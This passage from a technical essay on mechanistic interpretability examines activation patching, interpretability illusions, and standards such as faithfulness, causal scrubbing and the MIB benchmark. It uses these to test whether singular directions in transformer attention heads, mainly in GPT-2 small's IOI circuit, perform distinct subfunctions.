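A researcher can compare the damage to the target task with either the average or the largest damage to other tasks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses the largest, which is stricter because one badly affected task is enough to count against a head. But some of the other tasks may be damaged because they use the head for the same job. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are also active in lists, where they attend to items already mentioned. They raised GPT-2 small's accuracy at naming the missing item in a three-item list from 64% to 86% by setting three of the heads' components by hand. If removing one of these components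 harms both list recall and IOI, it is probably because both tasks require the model to avoid repeating something.

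## What does activation patching add, and when does it mislead?

Ablation can show that a direction matters without showing what information it carries. If removing one direction of an inhibition head hurts performance on the IOI task, the direction might carry the position that the name movers should avoid, or it might only supply a constant that they depend on. Activation patching tests the first possibility. If the direction carries the position of the repeated name, replacing its value with the one from a sentence with the names in the other order should make the model choose the wrong name.

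Patching can also correct conclusions drawn from attention weights. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer that reads a list of numbered coefficients describing an elliptic curve. Coefficient 31 had the largest patching effect of any input but received almost no attention. Coefficient 11 was one of the two most attended, yet it wasn't among the ten with the largest patching effects.

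### Moving one coefficient

To patch one OV direction, a researcher needs a source text, which supplies the new value, and a base text, which receives it:

1. Run the model on the source text and record the coefficient x̄·uₖ.
2. Run the model on the base text and replace the same coefficient with the recorded one.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and see how the prediction changes.

Activation patching uses the same arithmetic as an ablation that substitutes a value from another text, but the researcher predicts which answer the new value should produce. To patch a QK direction, one can replace the query's coefficient in the base run with its coefficient from the source run. If r_S and r_B are the residual streams at the query position in the source and base runs, the score of key j changes by σₖ(r_S·uₖ − r_B·uₖ)(vₖ·sⱼ)/8, which requires recomputing the softmax.

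The result of activation patching depends on which run supplies the value. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the direction can restore the right answer, while patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the model needs the direction. If two directions carry the same signal and either is enough, patching one clean value restores the answer, but patching one corrupted value doesn't change the answer because the other direction still carries the signal. If the model needs both directions, patching one clean value doesn't restore the answer, but patching one corrupted value ruins it. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss a direction that matters.

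The two texts should differ only in the property under test, with the same template and the same number of tokens, so that each position plays the same role in both. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) paired sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with copies that begin "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, so a patch that copied only the answer would change nothing, while one that moved the position signal should make the model say "John".

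They measured success by the share of predictions that flip to the wrong name, and by how much the patch reduces the difference between the two names' logits, as a percentage of the original difference. At 100% the logits are equal, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. The original difference averages about 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

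### Swapping pronouns in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues patched with averages instead of matched pairs. In sentences that call for "he", they replaced the coefficient of each gender-related OV direction with its average from "she" sentences, and vice versa. They also multiplied the resulting changes by up to 20.

The table gives the average logit difference between the correct pronoun and the opposite one, and, in brackets, the share of correct predictions that flipped.

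| Directions and sentences | Unaltered | Natural strength | × 2 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, "he" | 2.53 | −1.10 (83.5%) | −3.82 (100%) | −11.80 (100%) |
| All, "she" | 2.84 | 1.01 (4.7%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −9.87 (100%) |
| Masculine only, "he" | 2.53 | 0.60 (8.9%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | −3.53 (100%) |
| Feminine only, "she" | 2.84 | 2.05 (2.8%) | 0.35 (12.3%) | −4.75 (99.1%) |

At natural strength, swapping all the directions flipped most "he" predictions but hardly any "she" predictions. Flipping every "he" prediction took twice the natural strength. For "she", the lowest tested strength that flipped every prediction was five times the natural strength.

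The asymmetry may come mostly from something shifting every result by the same amount, about 0.9 towards "she", rather than from the directions themselves. In the first two rows, each extra unit of strength lowers the logit difference by about 2.7, whichever pronoun is right. But extending the lines back to a strength of zero gives about 1.6 for "he" sentences and 3.75 for "she" sentences, instead of the unaltered 2.53 and 2.84. The last two rows lead back to the same two values. A small difference in how the experiment recomputes the logits may be causing the shift. Running the experiment at a strength of zero, which should change nothing, would be an easy check.

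Without that shift, the swap at natural strength would leave the two pronouns almost tied in both kinds of sentence. That is still a large effect. The difference between the pronouns' logits changes by about 5.4 from a typical "he" sentence to a typical "she" sentence, and the swap accounts for 2.7, or half, of that change.

We learn much less from the amplified results. Ahmad and colleagues add the change to the final residual stream, just before the last rescaling and the unembedding. The experiment therefore measures the directions' direct effect on the logits and leaves out any effect through later layers. Adding enough of any vector that favours "she" over "he" will flip the answer, and the token lists had already shown that these vectors favour particular pronouns.

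Direction 11.7.SV0, for example, favours feminine words almost equally in both kinds of sentence, and swapping its average coefficients changes the output by only 0.4 units. At 20 times that strength, the change is 8.4 units, about the same as for 10.9.SV0 at natural strength. Ahmad and colleagues didn't include 11.7.SV0 in their swaps, but if they had, amplification would have made it look as if the model uses it to tell the sentences apart. An amplified effect shows that a direction can control the answer, which may be useful for steering a model, but it doesn't show that the model normally controls the answer that way.

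### Moving a question between lists

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) patched QK directions using values from real runs. They asked Llama-70B to pick an item from a list, such as the fruit from "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". Some heads in the middle layers, which they call filter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the item that fits the question. When they took a filter head's query from a prompt asking for a fruit and patched it into a run where the prompt asked for a vehicle from a different list, the head attended to the fruit in the new list.

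The main measure, called causality, is the share of trials in which the model ranks the intended item above everything else in the new list. The two lists share no items, and the source answer, the base answer and the intended item all differ, so a patch that copied an old answer would fail. In another test, the source prompt asked for a type of item that its list didn't contain. The patch still worked in 410 of 512 trials, so the query must carry something about the question itself.

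The first version of the experiment had a confound. In some failed trials, the model chose the item at the same position in the list as the source answer, so the query had also transferred that position. Averaging the query over several source prompts, each with the answer at a different position, raised the scores by 7 to 10 points.

To see whether whole heads were needed, the researchers decomposed the QK matrices, leaving out rotary position encoding, and trained a mask to select singular directions. They then moved only the selected coefficients of the query.

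| What they patched | Questions about objects | Questions about professions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole queries of the 79 filter heads | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Selected directions, all heads | 0.627 | 0.420 |
| Selected directions, heads before layer 52 | 0.811 | 0.773 |
| Selected directions, filter heads only | 0.766 | 0.752 |

Both the heads and the directions were selected using questions about objects, so questions about professions were new material. The filter heads' selected directions did nearly as well on professions. They scored about ten points below whole queries, but only the whole-query scores benefit from averaging, so the real gap may be small.

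This is better evidence for singular directions than the amplified pronoun swaps, because every coefficient comes from a real run at its natural strength. However, the researchers report no comparison with an equal number of random directions from the same heads, or with the selected directions after a rotation. The selected directions are also moved together, so the experiment shows that part of a head's query is enough to carry the question, but not that any single direction has its own function. One also can't assume that training selects the right directions, since leaving out those it had chosen from layer 52 onwards raised the score from 0.627 to 0.811.

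Patching the filter heads had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model then marks each item as a match or not while reading the list, and looks up the mark at the end. Replacing the items' representations with ones from neutral text, which removes the marks, reduced accuracy to 46%. The same replacement left accuracy at 96% when the question came after the list. A patch can therefore fail because the model gets the same information in another way.

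### Tracing a signal to its origin

Patching a head's input shows that a value matters to the head, but not which earlier component wrote that value. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a method for identifying those components, building on their 2024 work on sparse attention scores. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended without what those components wrote to that subspace.

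The method starts with relative attention and keeps the fewest singular directions whose contributions add up to the total. Because the residual stream is the sum of everything earlier components wrote, each direction's contribution splits into one term per component, and the method again keeps the fewest terms needed. This takes a single run and no second prompt.

Franco and Crovella then intervened on the signals they had found, which changed performance on the IOI task but barely changed the direction of the residual stream. They also found signals that keep a head's attention on the token it attends to by default, usually the first.

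Franco and colleagues' later method uses integrated gradients to determine which signals to remove first. Integrated gradients estimate a signal's effect by adding up gradients as the signal grows from zero to full size. For the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, the method reduced the average circuit from 688 components to 87.

These are claims about one head's attention on one prompt, and the later method guarantees them because it keeps removing signals until attention drops. They are weaker evidence of what a signal means. To test that, one could patch a single signal, for example by replacing what inhibition head 8.6 writes along one query direction of name mover 9.9 with its value from the sentence with reordered names. But Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small's IOI circuit depends heavily on the order of the names. The model may therefore use somewhat different mechanisms even for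 a carefully matched pair of sentences, and a value taken from one may not mean the same thing in the other.

### How a patch can switch on an unused direction

Even at natural strength, a patch can change the prediction through a direction that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies from text to text, but nothing later reads it. The second would affect the prediction if it changed, but it is always zero. Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0), and patch along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2. The source has a component of 1/√2 along d and the base has −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times d:

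(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in a normal run, and the prediction changes. The patch succeeds because it combines the first coordinate's variation between runs with the second coordinate's effect on the prediction. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't affect later layers, and neither does patching the whole activation, which gives (1, 0).

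Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer. On the IOI task, they trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. This second location comes after the inhibition heads have written their signal and just before the name movers.

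| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it in the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. The null space here is that of the MLP's output matrix, which discards at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions, so activations can vary in many ways without changing the MLP's output. Patching the direction in the residual stream, by contrast, had much the same effect as patching the whole residual stream.

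The same mechanism may explain why researchers could change a fact by editing the weights of a layer where the fact didn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, so an edit can also work by switching on a pathway the model wasn't using.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, and that a faithful representation can easily include some of that variation.

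They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. The third number carries the signal, but patching along the diagonal of the first two works just as well. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, this patch changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5.

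Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its null-space part and patching along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third number, which both sides consider the right direction. The remaining part was (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects this direction.

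This result depends on whether the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), whose length is only 0.45, is rescaled to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion worse, but the output is then exactly 5, so the third number passes. The illusory diagonal also passes, because the network has a single output. All but one dimension of the hidden space therefore lies in the null space, and the part of any direction outside the null space is the same apart from its length. Without rescaling, the diagonal does better than the right direction, with an output of 2.6. Wu and colleagues are therefore correct that the test is unreliable in this network, though for a different reason. The output matrix of a real MLP uses hundreds of dimensions, so this particular failure doesn't carry over to it.

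Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also criticise the logit measure, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. The original preference was 33 to 1, so the reduction they measured is not trivial.

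The criticism of the fact-editing experiments is more convincing, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only reproduces the source's answer would pass this test.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could be described as having two subspaces that carry the information and cancel each other out, though they find this implausible as a general account. Either way, patching one direction changes the prediction, but patching the whole component doesn't. Someone who reported only the first result would be wrong about where the model gets its answer.

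Wu and colleagues also trained a direction in the output of each attention head in layer 8. None of these directions flipped any predictions. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, but even a direction spanning both flipped fewer than 20% of predictions. Counting flips can miss partial effects, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment in which Merullo and colleagues steered head 9.9's attention with one vector from head 8.10. But it suggests that no single direction in one inhibition head determines the answer.

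This disagreement is part of a wider one about what interventions prove. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that causal interpretations of language models often go beyond the evidence, and that the theory of causal inference specifies what data or assumptions such claims require. A successful patch shows what the model does under that patch. Concluding that the model does the same in normal use also requires assuming that the patched state is like a normal one.

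### When singular directions are exposed to the error

A singular direction u of an OV matrix avoids the simplest form of the problem if its singular value is non-zero. In that case u is perpendicular to the matrix's null space, so a patch along u can't use variation that the head ignores. The null-space part of u is therefore always zero, and splitting u into that part and a remainder provides no information.

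The problem can still arise in what the head writes, because later components may ignore much of it. Suppose a head has two OV directions with

v₁ = (1, 1)/√2,  v₂ = (1, −1)/√2

and that later layers read only the second coordinate. In the base run the head writes (−1, 0), and in the source run (1, 0). Patching the first direction changes the output to (0, 1), and patching the second changes it to (0, −1). Each patch affects the prediction, in opposite ways, so a researcher could easily report two subfunctions that compete with each other. Patching both gives (1, 0), which has no effect at all.

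This false result is more likely in a near-degenerate block, where the two singular values are nearly equal. The SVD could just as easily have returned (1, 0) and (0, 1), and then neither patch would have had any effect. Whether the head appears to have two competing subfunctions or none therefore depends on a rotation that the weights barely determine. A QK matrix can produce the same false result if two directions normally make opposite contributions to the difference between two keys' scores and only one is patched.

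One advantage of singular directions over learned ones is that they are not trained to make a patch succeed. Distributed alignment search can combine a direction along which activations vary with one that affects the output, in whatever proportion makes the patch work best. But choosing the best of thousands of singular directions, or training a mask over them, brings back some of that freedom. Researchers should therefore select the directions on one set of texts and test them on another.

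### Checks on a successful patch

Several of the results above would have been misleading without a second patch or a look at the activations themselves. For a singular direction, three checks cover most of the risk:

1. **Patch the directions separately and together.** Include the others in the same near-degenerate block, and repeat the experiment after rotating the block. If two directions have opposite effects that cancel when both are patched, treat them as one unit.
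2. **Patch the whole head.** If this does nothing while one direction has a large effect, the rest of the head normally cancels that effect. A modest excess is less worrying. The learned direction in the residual stream also did better than the whole stream, by 140.7% to 123.6%, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful.
3. **Keep activations within their normal range.** Use natural strength, and compare the patched activation with those from ordinary runs.

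The third check has to consider combinations of coefficients. In the two-coordinate example, the patched component along the diagonal is 1/√2, the same as in the source run, and only the combination (0, 1) is abnormal. Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of change in GPT-2 small by plotting the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. The values for sentences with different name orders were similar before the patch but formed two clearly separate groups after it.

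A high cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after an intervention is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out that the intervention switched on a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. Franco and colleagues report values close to 0.99 after removing their signals. A vector can gain a new perpendicular component 14% as long as itself and still have a cosine of 0.99 with the original. If later heads read that component and it is normally zero, a change of this size could be enough to switch on such a pathway.

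## What must be shown before a subfunction is claimed?

A successful patch shows that a direction carries some information the model uses. To call the direction a subfunction, a researcher must also show that it performs a whole job and that the head's other jobs don't depend on it. Researchers have developed such standards for circuits, which are sets of heads and other components that perform a task together. Most of them can be adapted to sets of directions inside one head.

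### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit runs normally. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but remove any sign that a name has occurred twice.

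1. Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, compared with an F(M) of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
2. Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same parts.
3. Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Otherwise v is unnecessary.

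Completeness matters because some components can back up others. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The same could happen inside a head. Suppose either of two singular directions is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, and a researcher has found only the first. A head reduced to that direction still gives 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But removing that direction from both the reduced head and the full head reveals the second one, because the reduced head then gives 0 while the full head still gives 3.

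There are too many possible sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave only small gaps for the IOI circuit, but a search for the sets with the largest gaps found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the strictest standard. Every component passed the minimality test, although the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference.

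A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that suppress names had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But removing random sets of heads easily showed that this smaller circuit was incomplete.

Directions that the SVD has divided wrongly can also meet all three criteria. Suppose a head uses a single feature that lies halfway between two singular directions. The pair of directions is faithful and complete, and it is minimal because removing either one does damage. Counting directions would then give two subfunctions when the head has only one.

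### Testing what a part represents

Two other approaches test claims about what a part means, as well as whether it matters.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires researchers to state a hypothesis about which property of the input each part of the model depends on. They then replace each part's activation with its value on a random input that shares this property. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement value can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average performance should hardly change.

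Suppose we claim that a QK direction only distinguishes names from other words. To test this, we could replace the key coefficient of "Mary" with that of "Susan" from another sentence, and the coefficient of "went" with that of "gave". If the head's attention changes, the direction must also carry something else, such as which name it is. A vague hypothesis passes this test too easily. For example, if we claim that the direction depends on the entire sentence, we can only swap coefficients between identical sentences, so the attention cannot change.

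Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, compares the network with an explicit algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to certain activations. For the IOI task, one variable might be the position of the repeated name. An interchange intervention replaces this variable in the algorithm, and the corresponding activations in the network, with their values from a second input. The two should then give the same answer, and the score is the share of cases in which they do.

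| Approach | What the researcher replaces | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The model's behaviour |
| Causal scrubbing | Each activation, using an input that shares the relevant property | The model's average performance |
| Causal abstraction | One variable and the matching activations | Agreement between the algorithm and the network |

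### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what score to expect. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria similar to Wang's into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
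- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Of the six circuits tested, the two deliberately built into models passed all three tests. Among the four that researchers had found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

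These circuits are still far from arbitrary. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, and a small sample can easily miss one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

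### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and includes IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It measures faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its value on that prompt. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model.

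*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that MIB calculates f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and summarises the results with two measures. CPR is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best.

The best circuit can differ greatly between these measures. Leaving out the components that oppose the right answer can push f well above 1, which raises CPR even though the circuit no longer behaves like the model. In the 2025 shared task, the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from a method that averages four ways of scoring connections. The same method has a CMD of 0.03, but the two scores must come from different circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least about 1.43. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall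 winner because the best method depended on the metric.

This problem has continued in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a method with better CMD than the original MIB methods on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with another recent one, MAttr, which had the highest CPR but the worst CMD. Most of MAttr's CPR lead on MIB came from values of f above 1.

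For claims about subfunctions, CMD is the better measure because the aim is to explain what the head does whether or not it helps, including when the model answers incorrectly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the MIB questions that models answer correctly from those they get wrong. Llama answers 1,097 of the easy science questions in the test set correctly and 91 incorrectly. A circuit that matched the model only on the correct answers would not explain the model's errors.

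MIB's second track uses interchange interventions to find variables inside activation vectors. Some of its methods resemble the masks of Ahmad and colleagues because they train a mask over a fixed set of directions. One such set is the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Averaged over layers, masks over principal components scored lower than masks over the raw coordinates in all 14 comparisons. Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions, beat the raw coordinates in 13 of the 14. The differences were usually smaller at each method's best layer. Principal components of activations aren't singular vectors of weights, but the result suggests that a perpendicular basis ranked by size has no automatic advantage.

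### Why a good score may not be enough

One objection is that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that scores for published circuits change substantially with details of the ablation, such as whether researchers replace whole components or single connections, and whether the replacement is an average or a value from another input. In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacements came from altered sentences, but not when they were zeros.

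A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports IOI circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences that begin "Mary and John", where John is the repeated name, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on ones that begin "John and Mary". A circuit found on the second kind scored −0.25 on the first kind and 0.12 on the second. The scores differed more between test sets than between circuits. All four scores are poor, however, so the circuits may be too small.

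The reply to this objection is that each replacement tests something different, so different scores needn't contradict each other. Miller and colleagues themselves conclude that the ablation helps define the task a circuit must perform. A claim should therefore specify the replacement and the type of text, and it is stronger if it holds for more than one of each. Software such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), which combines thirteen circuit-finding methods with six diagnostics and matched baselines, makes such comparisons easier.

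A more fundamental objection is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to check candidate explanations systematically, including some trained on simple logic functions. They found different circuits that reproduced the same network's behavior, different interpretations of a single circuit, and different algorithms that passed the tests of causal abstraction.

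To claim that a head has subfunctions is to claim where one job ends and another begins. If two ways of dividing the head pass the same tests, the researcher has to find inputs for which they predict different results, or else claim only what they have in common. An explanation that isn't unique may still be enough for steering a model, as long as it lets us predict and control what the model does.

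Causal abstraction is also uninformative if the map between activations and variables can take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can rearrange the activations so that one coordinate holds whatever variable the researcher wants. In their experiments, maps of this kind matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the IOI task with 100% agreement, even though those models can't do the task.

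The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. In the 2025 shared task, a complex non-linear method averaged 83% at identifying a city's continent in Llama, while a simpler one scored 84%, so the extra flexibility wasn't needed there. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls to show that such methods find variables the model uses. This objection applies much less to singular directions, because their map is linear and comes from the weights.

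### Narrow tasks and broad text

Even a sound test can mislead if it covers only one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying how an attention head behaves across a broad range of text, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

Earlier work had described one of the model's heads as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, the head also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the parts of long words. When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

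The clusters are much better candidates for subfunctions inside one head than a set of token lists. But the researchers treat them as a source of hypotheses, since activations can look separate without affecting attention separately. For a more direct test, they propose building three heads that each do one job and checking whether the three together reproduce the original head.

A label also needs to be tested on inputs other than the examples that suggested it. The examples suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

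A second head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in broad text were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, copying content the model has already marked as relevant, and that this job may need many dimensions. If so, the head is a counterexample to the rule of thumb in Mechanistic Validity's online guide *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis* that a head with a single job should have one or two dominant singular values.

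The researchers tested a third head on 185 sentences they had written, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern. A label can therefore be almost always right on one kind of sentence and still describe only part of what a head does.

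### A sequence of tests for a direction

Together, these standards and objections suggest seven steps for testing a proposed subfunction.

| Step | What to do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability | Check the gaps, change the weights slightly and repeat the SVD | Vectors that a small error could have mixed |
| 2. Activity on data | Measure the direction's contribution on the task and on broad text | Idle directions and amounts that the softmax cancels |
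| 3. Necessity | Remove the direction, using at least two replacements and matched controls | Directions that are active during the job but not needed for it |
| 4. Sufficiency | Keep only this direction in the head, or patch its value from another input | Fragments of a larger mechanism |
| 5. Separate effects | Remove each proposed subfunction in turn and measure all the jobs | One job divided among several directions |
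| 6. New inputs | Predict the results for a new kind of input in advance | Labels that fit only the original examples |
| 7. Random bases | Repeat the tests with other directions from the same subspace | Results that would hold for almost any division of the subspace |

Doing the steps in this order saves work, because the first two take little effort and determine what the others should test. If a direction is unstable, the researcher should test its near-degenerate block as a unit instead. If the direction is active mainly outside the original task, the later tests need different text.

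A real subfunction can fail step 3 if it has a backup, so the researcher should also remove the suspected backup, as in the completeness test. If step 4 gives a positive result, the researcher must also run the checks for patches that switch on an unused pathway.

Step 5 has to measure the effects of removing a QK direction after the softmax. Before the softmax, removing one direction leaves the others' contributions unchanged however the matrix is split, so that independence is not evidence of separate jobs. It is also important to test the removal of a second direction, because if removing direction A impairs job a but not job b, job b may just be easier. The case is much stronger if removing direction B impairs b but not a.

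Wang and colleagues provide a good example of step 6. Their circuit detects which name has occurred twice, so they predicted that repeating the other name would make GPT-2 small more likely to choose the wrong one. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

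Step 7 addresses the problem of a single feature split between two directions. Let W_D be the sum of the singular directions under study. Choose random perpendicular unit vectors a₁, a₂, … that span the same space as their u's. Then

W_D = Σₖ aₖ(aₖᵀW_D)

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads along aₖ, and the terms add up exactly to W_D even if the singular values are unequal. The vectors they write are generally no longer perpendicular, but subfunctions don't require perpendicular vectors. The researcher can label and test these terms with the same effort as the singular directions. One possible score is the damage that removing a term does to its own job, minus the largest damage it does to any other job.

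Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits suggests how many random bases to try. The SVD has to beat at least 96 out of 100 random bases to show with 95% confidence that it does better than 90% of all random bases. Someone who tests all 64 directions of a head separately should correct for the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 99 out of 100.

### The case of head 9.6

In the best-known claim of this kind, Ahmad and colleagues assign separate roles to three directions in the QK matrix of GPT-2 small's name mover 9.6. They number the directions from one.

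| Direction | Proposed role | Contributions to attention scores | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Detects the start of the sequence | The first token scores 20–25 times as high as later ones | 0.53 |
| S7 | Separates entities from actions | Entities average 3.52, actions −4.44 | 0.64 |
| S28 | Makes entities salient | "Jerry" 5.68, "Susan" 4.05, "the" 0.50 | 0.97 |

This evidence partly meets step 2, because it shows that the directions respond to real sentences. For S7, the average difference between entities and actions is 7.96, or about 1 after the division by 8. All else being equal, this gives a name about 2.7 times as much attention as a verb. But in one example, where the right answer is "Jerry", S7 scores "Jerry" at 2.87 and "Mary" at 2.78. That difference changes the ratio of their attention weights by only about 1%, so although S7 may help the head find names, it hardly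 helps the head choose between these two.

One problem with the label for S28 is that the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second mentions of "Kevin" and "Marilyn" at 2.07. S28 may respond partly to position, since "and" comes between the first two names. Adding a long introductory clause would show whether the scores depend on how early a word comes in the sentence. The published figures come mainly from IOI sentences, with a few illustrations from other tasks, so they don't show how the three directions behave on a broad range of text.

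Step 1 remains open because Ahmad and colleagues don't report the gaps around these singular values or test whether the directions are stable under small changes. S1 may well be stable if its singular value is well above the rest, but S7 and S28 are further down the list of singular values, which are closely spaced in most heads of GPT-2 small.

The masks don't establish necessity, because the researchers trained them all together and didn't remove these three directions one at a time. The size of a mask is also a poor measure of importance. If the mask training has converged, any mask strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

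−∂KL/∂mₖ = λ

where λ is the penalty for keeping directions, so strengthening any of the three slightly would bring the same benefit. The mask of 0.97 for S28 therefore doesn't mean that it matters almost twice as much as S1, with 0.53. If training stopped before convergence, the masks are even harder to interpret.

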